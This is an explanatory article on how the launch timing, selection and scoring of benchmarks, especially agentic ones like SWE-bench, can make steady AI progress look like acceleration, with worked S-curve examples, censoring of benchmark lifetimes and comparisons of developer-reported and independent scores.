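# How the timing and selection of agentic benchmarks affect apparent rates of AI progress

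## How benchmark scores become a rate of progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. AI researchers use benchmarks to compare models and to track how they improve from year to year. In an agentic benchmark, the model receives a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a command-line terminal or a copy of a software project, and takes many steps before the outcome is scored.

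Much of the public argument about whether AI progress is speeding up relies on charts of benchmark scores. The typical chart starts near zero, climbs slowly for a while and then rises steeply. That shape comes partly from the models and partly from the habit of publishing a benchmark when the best models fail most of it. With that timing, even perfectly steady improvement would produce much the same curve.

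### From a single task to a frontier line

In the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, each task gives the agent a real problem report from a popular Python project on GitHub, and the agent edits the project's code. A program called the grader then runs the project's tests. It passes the edit only if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. The score is the share of tasks that the agent passes.

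*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls each attempt at a task a trial. Evaluators choose how many trials to run and how many must succeed, and the same agent's score changes with that choice. An agent that succeeds in 75 percent of its trials has about a 42 percent chance of passing three out of three and about a 98 percent chance of passing at least one.

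A language model by itself only takes in text and puts out text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, instructions, memory and limits. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, uses the definition common among developers, that an agent is a model plus a harness. The glossary also distinguishes the harness in a narrower sense (the loop that calls the model, carries out its tool requests and decides when to stop) from the scaffold (the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from). Many developers use "harness" for both. The broad sense is good enough for reading scores, because a score always reflects both the model and the harness, so two companies can test the same model on the same tasks and publish different numbers.

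A leaderboard is a public table that ranks such scores. To turn it into a trend, an analyst plots each model at its release date and keeps only those that beat every earlier model. These form the frontier line, which shows the best score any model had reached by each date. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls it the frontier envelope. The line can never fall, however many weak models come out. It can also rest on few data points. Krakauer's data cover 39 models, but the lines for five well-known benchmarks have only seven to ten points each.

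Small choices in how a trend is drawn can change the apparent rate of progress. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses four versions of its data. One keeps only record-setting models, another keeps the main numbered releases of three large developers, a third carries the current record forward day by day, and the last draws straight lines between records. The straight lines address the distortion that arises when developers change how often they release models. If ability inside the laboratories rises steadily and developers release one model a year, the public record trails the laboratories by six months on average. If developers then switch to monthly releases, the lag shrinks to about two weeks, and the record gains more than five months of progress without any change in the underlying speed. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held under all four methods, but few published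 charts come with such a check.

### Three meanings of acceleration

People who say that progress is accelerating may mean that a benchmark's scores are rising by more points per year than before. This is the acceleration people see on a chart, and it describes only one test.

People who say AI progress is accelerating may instead mean that latent ability is growing faster than before. Latent ability is a skill level that statisticians estimate from scores, on a scale with no ceiling at 100 percent. Steady progress is a straight line on that scale, and the line gets steeper when progress accelerates.

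Or they may mean that a doubling time has become shorter. This sense suits quantities that grow by multiplication, such as the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A one-hour horizon that doubles every six months reaches 4 hours after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three. The yearly additions are 3, 12 and 48 hours, so the curve gets steeper on a linear axis even though the doubling time has not changed. Epoch AI therefore plots the logarithm of the horizon, which makes a constant doubling time appear as a straight line.

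Latent ability and doubling time are closely related. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one ability scale and compares the result with METR's time horizons. The formula e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58) accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Under this formula, each fixed step in ability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. The paper estimates that frontier ability grows by 0.55 units a year, which means the horizon doubles every four to five months. If ability grew twice as fast, the doubling time would halve. Benchmark points gained per year have no fixed relation to either ability or doubling time.

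### Steady progress on an S-shaped curve

The reason is the shape of the curve that links ability to score. Ho and colleagues use the simplest plausible one, a relative of the item response theory behind standardised exams:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model scores 50 percent. Far below that point, the curve of score against ability is flat near zero, because a weak model and an even weaker one both fail every task. Ho and colleagues observe that the original GPT and the clearly better GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Far above the midpoint, the curve flattens again near 100 percent. In between, each additional unit of ability lets a model solve many more tasks.

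If the slope is 1, a benchmark on which the best model scores 5 percent at launch has a difficulty 2.94 units above that model's ability, because 1 / (1 + e^2.94) is 0.05. If the best model's ability then grows at a constant rate of 1.5 units a year, a figure chosen for illustration, the gap shrinks by 1.5 units a year.

| Years since launch | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Points gained that year | Score if the launch score was 1% | Score if the launch score was 50% |
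|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 5% | | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | −1.44 | 19% | 14 | 4% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 51% | 32 | 17% | 95% |
| 3 | 1.56 | 83% | 31 | 48% | 99% |
| 4 | 3.06 | 96% | 13 | 80% | over 99% |

All three columns show the same models improving at the same speed. The benchmark that starts at 5 percent gains 14 points in its first year, 32 in its second and 13 in its fourth. A journalist could truthfully report after the second year that the yearly gain had more than doubled, and after the fourth that progress had slowed. On the benchmark that starts at 50 percent, yearly gains shrink from the beginning. On the one that starts at 1 percent, scores barely rise in the first year and then climb much faster.

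The pattern in the table follows from the curve's derivative: the score's rate of change equals the rate of growth in ability times score × (1 − score). *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) derives the same expression for a different variable, the time an agent spends working on a task. The value of score × (1 − score) is 0.0475 at a score of 5 percent and 0.25 at 50 percent, so the same growth in ability adds over five times as many points per year at 50 percent as at 5 or 95 percent.

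The slope depends on how the builders chose their tasks. If the tasks are all of similar difficulty, models become able to do them at around the same time, which makes the slope steeper. Doubling the slope in the example takes the benchmark from 5 to 51 to 96 percent in two years, again with unchanged growth in ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes the general objection that scores lack natural units. A builder can also stretch one part of the scale without meaning to.

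Real benchmark scores may not follow an S-curve as closely as the algebra suggests. Krakauer fitted three shapes to each of five frontier lines. A logistic curve, the symmetrical S used above, fitted best for the general-knowledge test MMLU and for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, levelling off at 94 and 92 percent respectively. A straight line fitted better for two mathematics tests. The best fit for the coding test HumanEval was a lopsided S with a ceiling of 104 percent, which no model can reach. Each line has so few points that the shapes are hard to tell apart, and none of the five tests is an agentic benchmark. The S-curve is most reliable near the two ends of the scale, where scores have no room to move, and less reliable as a description of how scores on any particular benchmark rise.

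### Why recent benchmarks seem to show a speed-up

Builders try to launch their benchmarks at the bottom of the curve. The early bends and the late ones would roughly cancel only if launches fell at random points. Konwinski (2024), in *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compared a good benchmark to the small automatic checks that programmers write before the code that will pass them, because today's best systems should fail it. The model example was SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, on which the best system then scored 12.5 percent. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a launch score between 0.1 and 10 percent for the best models and treats a test as already dead if they score 80 percent at launch. It also cites a rule from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, who wants questions so hard that a model three times better than today's would still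 score zero.

The advice is sensible, since a test that every model passes cannot be used to rank them. But every launch score in the recommended range is on the lower bend of the curve. In the worked example, a benchmark that starts at 10 percent takes about 18 months to reach the steepest point, while one that starts at 0.1 percent takes more than four and a half years.

An observer who follows mainly the benchmarks of the last two years can see acceleration even when ability grows steadily. Suppose one new benchmark appears each year, the best model of the day always scores 5 percent on it at launch, and ability grows by 1.5 units a year. At the end of any year, the top score has risen from 5 to 19 percent on the one-year-old benchmark and from 5 to 19 to 51 percent on the two-year-old one. Scores rise fastest 1.96 years after launch, so the two-year window covers almost exactly the part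 of the curve that bends upward and leaves out the part that flattens. Five years later, the observer's chart will show the same scores on newer benchmarks, and progress will again seem to be accelerating.

An observer who kept every benchmark from the last four years would instead see steady progress. Scores on those tests rise by 14, 32, 31 and 13 points in one year, about 90 in total, and the total is the same in each of the next two years. Scores also rise no faster on the newest tests than on earlier ones, taking two years to go from 5 to 51 percent on each. If progress were really accelerating, that rise would take less time with each generation of tests, provided that the tests had similar slopes and launch scores.

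In practice, few people keep using the old tests. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), models master the easy items first, the share of items that still separates good models from better ones shrinks, and researchers have to keep replacing their tests, a cycle the paper calls a treadmill. Wei recalls in *Successful language model evals* that the language-understanding suites GLUE and SuperGLUE saturated so fast that nobody could show big gains on them, and people stopped using them.

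Counts of published scores also suggest that developers move from older benchmarks to harder ones. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered the scores that developers published for 117 models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Four of those models had a HumanEval score and ten had a score on GSM8K, an old set of school arithmetic problems, while 56 had a score on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection of academic questions. The turnover is not immediate, since 61 models had a score for the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics contest, which had little headroom left by the study's measure. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though, as that paper notes, a developer may also leave a test out because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

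So charts tend to omit the part of the curve where scores flatten, and when they include it, it makes progress look slower than it is. Near the ceiling only the hardest tasks remain, and Anthropic's guide notes that large improvements then produce only small rises in score. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt coding tests missed the model's gains on longer and more complex work.

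The two-year window has exceptions, since scores on some benchmarks level off sooner. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models score near the best result yet seen and so close together that the differences are within measurement error. By its index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were highly saturated, including 42.9 percent of those less than two years old.

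The exact count is open to some doubt because it depends on how the index treats test size. The index treats a test of 500 tasks as if it had about 22, to stop very large tests from dominating. If the best model on such a test scores 80 percent and the fifth-best scores 77, the index is 0.94 out of 1, which is "very high" saturation. With the full 500 tasks, it would be 0.26, which is "low". When Akhtar and colleagues used the full task counts across their whole set, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks kept their saturation label.

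It has also become harder to build a benchmark on which models start with low scores. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, recalls when it was "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero". His colleague Tom Adamczewski, who helped build MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents must recreate existing programs without seeing the source code, says models had mastered many of its early tasks before it was released. If more benchmarks launch with scores already halfway up the curve, the selection effect will start to create apparent slowdowns in progress.

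### Other distortions

The timing of launches is one of several things that can bend or shift a frontier line.

Builders often filter their tasks by discarding those a current model solves. This keeps tasks the model failed by chance, so later models gain points partly through regression to the mean. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, by the pseudonymous researcher shash42, describes the extreme case. If a model solves 70 percent of a pool and the builder keeps only the rest, that model scores zero on the remaining tasks, but a new model that is no better could score 70 percent if the two models' errors were independent.

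Developers usually report scores first, and independent checks follow weeks to months later, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). Both developers and third parties often omit the settings needed to reproduce their results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) traced 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5, 27 of them from first-party sources, and found that 95 percent of the 213 lacked these settings.

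Adding models to a leaderboard late distorts the apparent dates of progress. Akhtar and colleagues found that many leaderboards lack regular updates and omit new models. If a strong model is added a year late, plotted progress can stay flat for that year and then jump.

The same model can score differently when a benchmark is run or graded differently. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the computations in published research. After Anthropic's staff fixed faults in the grading and tasks and used a less restrictive harness, it scored 95 percent.

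### When the acceleration is real

None of this shows that progress has been steady, since real acceleration would also produce steep curves. Both steady and accelerating progress predict that scores on a benchmark that starts near zero will soon climb sharply, so steepness alone is weak evidence for either.

A single benchmark can sometimes reveal a change in the rate of progress. Suppose that in the worked example the growth of ability doubles after the first year, from 1.5 units to 3. The scores then run 5, 19 and 83 percent instead of 5, 19 and 51. An analyst who converts them to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, recovers a step of 1.5 followed by a step of 3, whereas steady progress would have given two equal steps. The method assumes that the curve is logistic, and it is less reliable when scores are low. On a test of 100 tasks, the difference between three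 and eight solved tasks at launch amounts to about one unit, or eight months of progress in the example.

The ceiling can also hide an acceleration. If the rate of progress doubles in the fourth year, when the score is already 83 percent, the score ends that year at 99 percent instead of 96, a difference of only three points.

Comparing several benchmarks reintroduces the problem that their slopes and difficulties are unknown. Ho and colleagues warn that a run of tests saturating in quick succession may mislead for this reason. Still, such runs are not always accidents of timing. Burnham recalls one wave of saturation around GPT-4 and another with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and sees a third in the recent success of coding agents. In the worked example, with one launch a year, saturation would come at regular intervals. Waves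 that coincide with identifiable changes in the models fit better with real jumps, although Burnham describes them from recollection rather than measurement.

The stronger evidence for acceleration comes from scales without a ceiling. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis fitted eight kinds of trend to four such measures and tested how well each trend predicted the scores of later models. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. The fourth, built from the coding test WeirdML V2, showed no such evidence and was best fitted by a single straight line, but it had only about a year of data from before the other three sped up. Those three draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

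## Charts showing that benchmarks are solved faster and faster

Some charts of AI progress compare many benchmarks and show models reaching human level on each newer one sooner than on the last. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues published the best-known version in *Dynabench* (2021). They wrote that machine-learning models used to need decades to surpass human performance on a benchmark and now routinely did so within a few years. None of their benchmarks is agentic, but the chart is relevant to today's claims because it also made progress appear to speed up suddenly, in the years around 2018.

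### What the chart includes

The chart has six lines: MNIST (recognising handwritten digits), Switchboard (transcribing conversations), ImageNet (classifying photographs), two versions of the reading test SQuAD, and the language suite GLUE. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update that Kiela wrote with three colleagues at an AI company, gives the scaling formula:

scaled score = (model's score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

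The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so every line begins at −1 and reaches human level at 0. If the first model scored 70 percent on a test and people score 90, a later model that scores 85 percent appears at −0.25.

This scaling draws every benchmark's initial gap to human level at the same size, whatever the real gap was. If the first model had scored 88 percent instead of 70, a gain of two points would have taken the line to human level. A steep line can therefore mean that the first model scored close to human level. Beating the human score also doesn't prove human-level ability. Kiela and colleagues warned that the score rested on narrow criteria, and that models which beat it still failed on simple examples.

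They left out at least two benchmarks that their own text discusses. One was ANLI, a test of logical inference published in 2020, with questions that people wrote to fool the models of the day. Models that scored over 90 percent on older inference tests could not exceed 50 percent on its later rounds, so its line would have run far below zero. The other was SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, where models already topped the leaderboard. Including it would have strengthened the impression of speed, so the omissions did not all favour one conclusion.

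By 2023 Kiela and the three co-authors considered the plot "hopelessly outdated" and added newer language benchmarks. Some of the new curves were slightly less steep than the old. In the post, they attributed this to harder tests and to a change in method, since researchers had begun to test models with few or no worked examples. The curve for the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard was still well below human level. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, a version of the chart with twelve benchmarks and data up to 2023, was still online in late 2026.

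### Why recent lifetimes look short

In these charts, a benchmark's lifetime is the time from its publication until a model matches people on it. If no model has done so yet, statisticians call the lifetime censored, meaning that it is known only to exceed the benchmark's present age. If an analyst averages only the completed lifetimes, the average leaves out recent benchmarks unless models matched people on them quickly.

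Suppose that at the start of every year developers release three benchmarks, which models beat after one, three and eight years. The true average lifetime is then always four years. At the start of 2025, an analyst collects every benchmark that models have beaten.

| Year of launch | Age in 2025 | Lifetimes the analyst can measure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 8–10 years | 1, 3 and 8 years | 4 years |
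| 2018–2022 | 3–7 years | 1 and 3 years | 2 years |
| 2023–2024 | 1–2 years | 1 year | 1 year |

The measured lifetime falls from four years to one although nothing has changed. If the analyst repeats the exercise in 2030, the benchmarks from 2018 to 2022 will average four years and the newest will again average one. Whenever an analyst does this, lifetimes will appear to have fallen sharply just beforehand.

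The 2021 chart is susceptible to this problem. GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 were released in 2018, so their measured lifetimes could not exceed about three years, whereas MNIST, released in 1998, could have had a measured lifetime of more than two decades.

Censoring cannot explain everything, though. In the example, a third of the old benchmarks were also solved within a year. If lifetimes had really been constant, some benchmarks from the 1990s should also have been solved quickly, but the chart has too few from that decade to check. A simple way to avoid the bias is to fix a window, such as two years, and calculate the share of all benchmarks from each launch year that were solved within it. In the example, that share is one third every year. The analyst has to leave out benchmarks launched less than two years ago and count unsolved ones in the total.

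Published lifetimes also show less of a trend than the chart suggests. A 2026 version by Reshmi Ghosh gives lifetimes of about 14 years for MNIST, 3 for ImageNet, 2 for SQuAD, 1.2 for GLUE, 1.6 for SuperGLUE, 4 for the general-knowledge test MMLU, 2 for the arithmetic test GSM8K and 1 for the science test GPQA. Most of the fall comes from MNIST, and there is no steady decline from GLUE onwards. The figures also depend on when counting starts. ImageNet came out in 2009 and models beat the human error rate around 2015, so counting from publication gives six years instead of three. Contextual AI and Ghosh disagree about whether GLUE or SuperGLUE was solved faster.

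### Thousands of benchmarks up to 2022

A handful of famous benchmarks is a poor sample. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) covers the same period with a much larger sample of 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public repository of published results. Only 51 percent had results from three or more dates. The rest had results from too few dates to show much of a trend, and charts of famous benchmarks leave them out.

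Ott and colleagues kept the benchmarks with at least five record scores spread over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since some benchmarks have several metrics, and they used an algorithm to sort the curves into three groups by shape. Scores grew continuously in 460 curves, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and stayed nearly flat before a late burst in 241. So fewer than a quarter of the curves had the slow start and sudden climb that people now associate with benchmarks. That would fit the S-shaped curve if many of the older tests launched with scores well above zero, but they did not examine launch scores.

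Ott and colleagues point out that a curve may level off because technical progress has stalled or researchers have lost interest, not necessarily because scores have reached a ceiling. They had no human baseline for most of the tests, so they measured each gain against the highest reported score.

Large gains on language benchmarks clustered somewhat around 2018 and 2019, when GLUE was solved. The study tentatively attributes this to a jump in language ability while the benchmarks still had room for scores to rise. But the creation of new language benchmarks had also sped up strongly between 2015 and 2018. With many more benchmarks, more would have been solved quickly even if the typical lifetime had stayed the same, and anyone looking for striking examples to chart would have had more to choose from.

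In a check of 20 datasets, Papers With Code held only about a third of the record-setting results, and such gaps can make steady progress look like a jump. The number of apparently abandoned benchmarks peaked in 2021. Ott and colleagues attribute this partly to their data ending in mid-2022, because a benchmark between two results looks the same as one that researchers have given up.

### Saturation by age

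Akhtar and colleagues, whose count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 includes 14 in the "very high" category, also compared benchmarks of different ages. Their index starts from the gap between the best and the fifth-best score. They divide this gap by its standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically move it, and calculate:

saturation index = e^(−ratio²)

A tie gives an index of 1, and a gap of one standard error gives 0.37. Saturation counts as "high" at 0.7 or above, meaning a gap of at most about 0.6 standard errors.

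Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle one and 0.60 for the oldest. These differences were not statistically significant. But when Akhtar and colleagues fitted a model with many factors at once, age was one of the two most consistent predictors. The other was the number of test questions, but that link is partly built into the index, since a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same scores.

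The weak effect of age seems at first to support the idea that benchmark lifetimes have shortened. Suppose that every benchmark had the same chance of saturating in any given year, and that the youngest group was one year old on average. If 43 percent saturate in the first year, about 94 percent should have saturated after five. The actual share was far lower, which is what we would expect if newer benchmarks saturated much faster than older ones did.

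Other explanations fit equally well. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so easy ones may saturate at once while hard ones last for years. The sample is also selective. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, which favours new tests that were adopted quickly. Every benchmark also needed a reasonably current leaderboard, which excludes old tests that nobody runs any more, many of which had probably saturated.

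The index can also label a benchmark saturated when models have solved very little of it, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. If the best model solves 5 percent of a 500-task test and the fifth-best solves 2 percent, the index is 0.74, or "high". Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and caution against treating tied low scores as a solved task. The problem matters a good deal for estimating lifetimes because low, closely bunched scores are common on new benchmarks, and the 42.9 percent may include some of these.

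A snapshot of this kind shows how many benchmarks of each age are saturated at one moment. It cannot separate the effect of a benchmark's age from the effect of its release year, because all benchmarks of the same age came out around the same time. To tell whether benchmarks saturate faster than they used to, researchers would need the date each one saturated, so that they could compare 2019 benchmarks at age two with 2023 benchmarks at age two.

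A rival explanation for fast saturation is that answers to public tests leak into the models' training data. If leaks were the main cause, tests with hidden questions should last longer. In the same data, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and their slides list private test sets among the safeguards that do not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the analysis could have missed even a sizeable protective effect. The result suggests that keeping questions private is not enough to prevent saturation, but it does not rule out that leaks speed it up.

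### Tests that drop out of view

Leading developers have stopped reporting other old tests besides MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* also found no published scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 or the coding tests HumanEval and MBPP for the four leading models it surveyed in August 2026. Indian developers still reported all three, with a best score of 98.6 on MATH-500. Developers also leave out some unsaturated tests. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in the survey on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, but Anthropic published no result for it on three other coding benchmarks where scores were still spread out.

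People who compile overviews make similar choices. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, a member of the AI Index steering committee, explained that researchers had analysed about 50 benchmarks and printed just over 20. They left some out because scores had barely moved. Parli's example was ImageNet, where the best accuracy was 91 percent in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points in 2022. Leaving out such benchmarks can make progress look much faster. If 20 printed benchmarks gained ten points each and 30 unprinted ones gained one, the printed average would be 10 points, while the average across all 50 would be 4.6.

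Many other benchmarks are not reported for long enough to have a measurable lifetime. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 percent were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5 percent in only one model release. Baack and colleagues argue that developers use these scores mainly to tell a story of progress. The data cover only one year, so they do not show whether the turnover is getting faster.

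Leaving out a benchmark whose scores hardly improve hides how long it is taking to solve. Readers are less likely to notice its absence than that of a saturated benchmark, because it may never have become well known. Both omissions leave readers with benchmarks whose scores rose quickly and recently. Running old benchmarks on new models would help, but Epoch AI says the main limit on its study of acceleration is the shortage of benchmarks that span a wide range of models.

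### The case that lifetimes have shortened

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that evaluations meant to be challenging for years are now "saturated in months". Its main example is Humanity's Last Exam, on which leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year. Steady progress also produces a rise of that size in the middle of an S-curve. Later in the chapter, the report says harder tests stay useful for "only a few years", which is close to what Kiela and colleagues wrote in 2021.

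The chapter includes a successor to the Dynabench chart, with eleven benchmarks and data from 2012 to 2025. It plots each year's best score as a percentage of the human score, so the scale no longer depends on the score at launch. It includes two agentic benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, on which models were still below the human level. The chart therefore relies less on tests that models have already beaten, though the editors still chose which benchmarks to show.

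People who build benchmarks also report short lifetimes. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion, the interviewer said that benchmarks typically last months, and very good ones a year or two. Burnham cited GPQA as a durable benchmark. It appeared at the end of 2023 and, in Burnham's view, saturated only in the winter of 2025, so it lasted about twice as long as GLUE did in 2018 and 2019. GPQA took unusual effort to build, with experts checking one another's questions. By contrast, some mathematics tests saturated completely as soon as OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out.

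Even if new benchmarks last as long as old ones did, models could be improving faster, because builders may now make tests that are much harder for current models than GLUE was for the models of its time. The clearest example is MirrorCode, where agents succeeded early even though its builders meant it to be very hard. Censoring cannot explain that result, because the builders chose the tasks before they knew how models would do. However, MirrorCode is only one benchmark, and its tasks have exact specifications that let agents check their work as they go.

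Recent saturation is also concentrated in one style of test. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares this style obsolete, describing it as text questions that have easily graded answers and that experts can solve within hours. On one test of reading very long inputs, Claude Mythos scored 80 percent, while earlier models had scored below 40. But when Epoch AI's staff photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked which step of the manual first used each part, the top models of that spring were right only about 40 percent of the time.

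## SWE-bench: from launch to retirement

SWE-bench has one of the steepest and most quoted score curves of any agentic benchmark. The best published result rose from about 2 percent in October 2023 to 97 percent by September 2026. The tasks, the harnesses and the people doing the testing also changed in that time, so the curve doesn't measure model improvement alone.

### The task and the first scores

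*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task is based on an issue, GitHub's term for a report of a bug or a missing feature, that programmers had already resolved. Their pull request, a proposed change to the code, included the tests that now grade the agent. The agent never sees those tests, and this later caused a good deal of trouble.

At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 45 tasks, or 1.96 percent. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its change in a single response rather than working as an agent. Five months later the SWE-bench team announced SWE-agent, a harness that lets a model look through the project, edit files and run code. SWE-agent solved 12.47 percent of the tasks.

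Much of that jump probably came from the harness. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) compares leaderboard entries that used GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks. GPT-4 solved 2.7 percent of them with an early harness that only retrieved files and 28.3 percent with a later one called CodeR. A frontier line through those two entries would show a tenfold improvement without any new model.

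### A cleaner subset with higher scores

By August 2024 the best agent had reached 20 percent on the full benchmark, and OpenAI had found that many of the remaining tasks were unfair. In one task, the issue reported that a setting in the scikit-learn library had no effect. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read.

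OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3 percent of the tasks. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks to make a set called SWE-bench Verified. It kept as many as possible of those that would take a programmer more than an hour and chose the others at random.

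GPT-4o, running in a harness called Agentless, had solved 16 percent of the full benchmark, but it solved 33.2 percent of Verified. If it did equally well on all the tasks that passed the review, it solved only about 8 percent of those the reviewers rejected. OpenAI acknowledged that Verified leaned towards easier tasks, but showed that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the review had removed impossible tasks. The correction was reasonable, but scores from before and after it could not be plotted as a single trend.

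The new subset also made later progress look faster. Score × (1 − score) is 0.13 at 16 percent and 0.22 at 33.2 percent, so the same improvement in ability adds about two-thirds more points on Verified. The record on the full benchmark was still about 34 percent in April 2025, months after OpenAI announced a score above 70 percent on Verified.

### The rise from 4.4 to 71.7 percent

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) drew the best-known conclusion from these scores. It states that the best model solved 4.4 percent of SWE-bench at the end of 2023, and that OpenAI's o3 had reportedly solved 71.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified by early 2025. Its web summary, *Technical Performance* (2025), lists SWE-bench under the heading "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever."

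The index credits its chart to the SWE-bench leaderboard and to OpenAI, which had announced o3 in December 2024, but does not identify the system that scored 4.4 percent. The figure is most likely a 2023 system's score on Verified, calculated after the subset appeared in 2024. It differs from the launch score and corresponds to exactly 22 tasks on Verified. On the full benchmark, it would mean about 101 solved tasks, more than twice as many as Claude 2 solved.

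If so, the two numbers at least come from the same set of tasks, but much else differs besides the model. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company tested an early version of o3.

| | The 4.4 percent score | The 71.7 percent score |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Probably Verified, scored afterwards | Verified |
| Harness | Probably file retrieval without an agent | Not described |
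| Attempts | Not stated | Up to five tries to produce a patch, with results averaged over three trials |
| Technical failures | Not stated | OpenAI repeated the run until it got a valid result |
| Source | Public leaderboard | The model's developer |
| Model's status | Not stated | Early version, not yet released |
| Time since the benchmark's publication | Up to three months | About 14 months |

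The time since publication matters because later models had more chance to train on text about the benchmark. The rule about five tries is ambiguous, since a failed try could mean that the model produced no usable patch (an edit to the code) or that its patch failed the hidden tests. The second reading would be far more generous because the model would get several chances at the right answer.

Log-odds, the scale on which steady progress makes equal steps, can help estimate how much of the rise came from better harnesses and how much from better models. The rise from 4.4 to 71.7 percent is 4.0 units. Changing GPT-4's harness raised its score on Lite by 2.7 units, and the step from GPT-4o with Agentless to o3 added 1.6. Better harnesses could therefore account for more than half of the rise and better models for most of the rest. This estimate is rough because Lite is a different set of tasks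 and the step to o3 includes whatever OpenAI's own harness contributed.

Even so, 1.6 units is a large improvement between a model from May 2024 and one from December. The largest part, 22.8 percentage points, came between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. The change of harness between those two is unknown, so it is unclear from the score how much of the jump came from the new model.

Ratios exaggerate the rise further. A personal page called *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline* describes the increase from Claude 2's 1.96 percent to 80.9 percent in November 2025 as a "41x improvement", although the first score is from the full benchmark and the second is from Verified. Starting from 4.4 percent would give a factor of 18.

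### What developers report on launch day

Most quoted scores come from the companies that built the models. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49 percent on Verified, up from the previous record of 45 percent. Anthropic used a fairly simple harness, with one prompt and two tools, but had adjusted the tools to suit the model. For example, the model sometimes lost track of which folder it was in, so Anthropic made the editing tool accept only full file paths.

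Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 38.0 percent on *SWE-bench Verified* and GPT-4o at 29.8 percent. Their developers had reported 49 and 33.2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newer model, therefore leads by about 16 points in the developers' figures and about 8 in the independent ones, so a trend line through the developers' figures would be about twice as steep.

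Companies that sell coding agents have even more freedom. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes an entry that scored 65.4 percent by using Claude for the main work and O1, from a rival developer, to combine the results. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* reports a score of 76.1 percent on the first attempt and 81.2 percent when any of three attempts may succeed. That five-point difference comes purely from the counting rule, and it is larger than many gaps between successive record holders. Readers often cannot tell what they are comparing. Martinez (2025) studied all 99 entries on the Verified leaderboard at the time and found the design of many unclear, because the organisers did not require detailed documentation.

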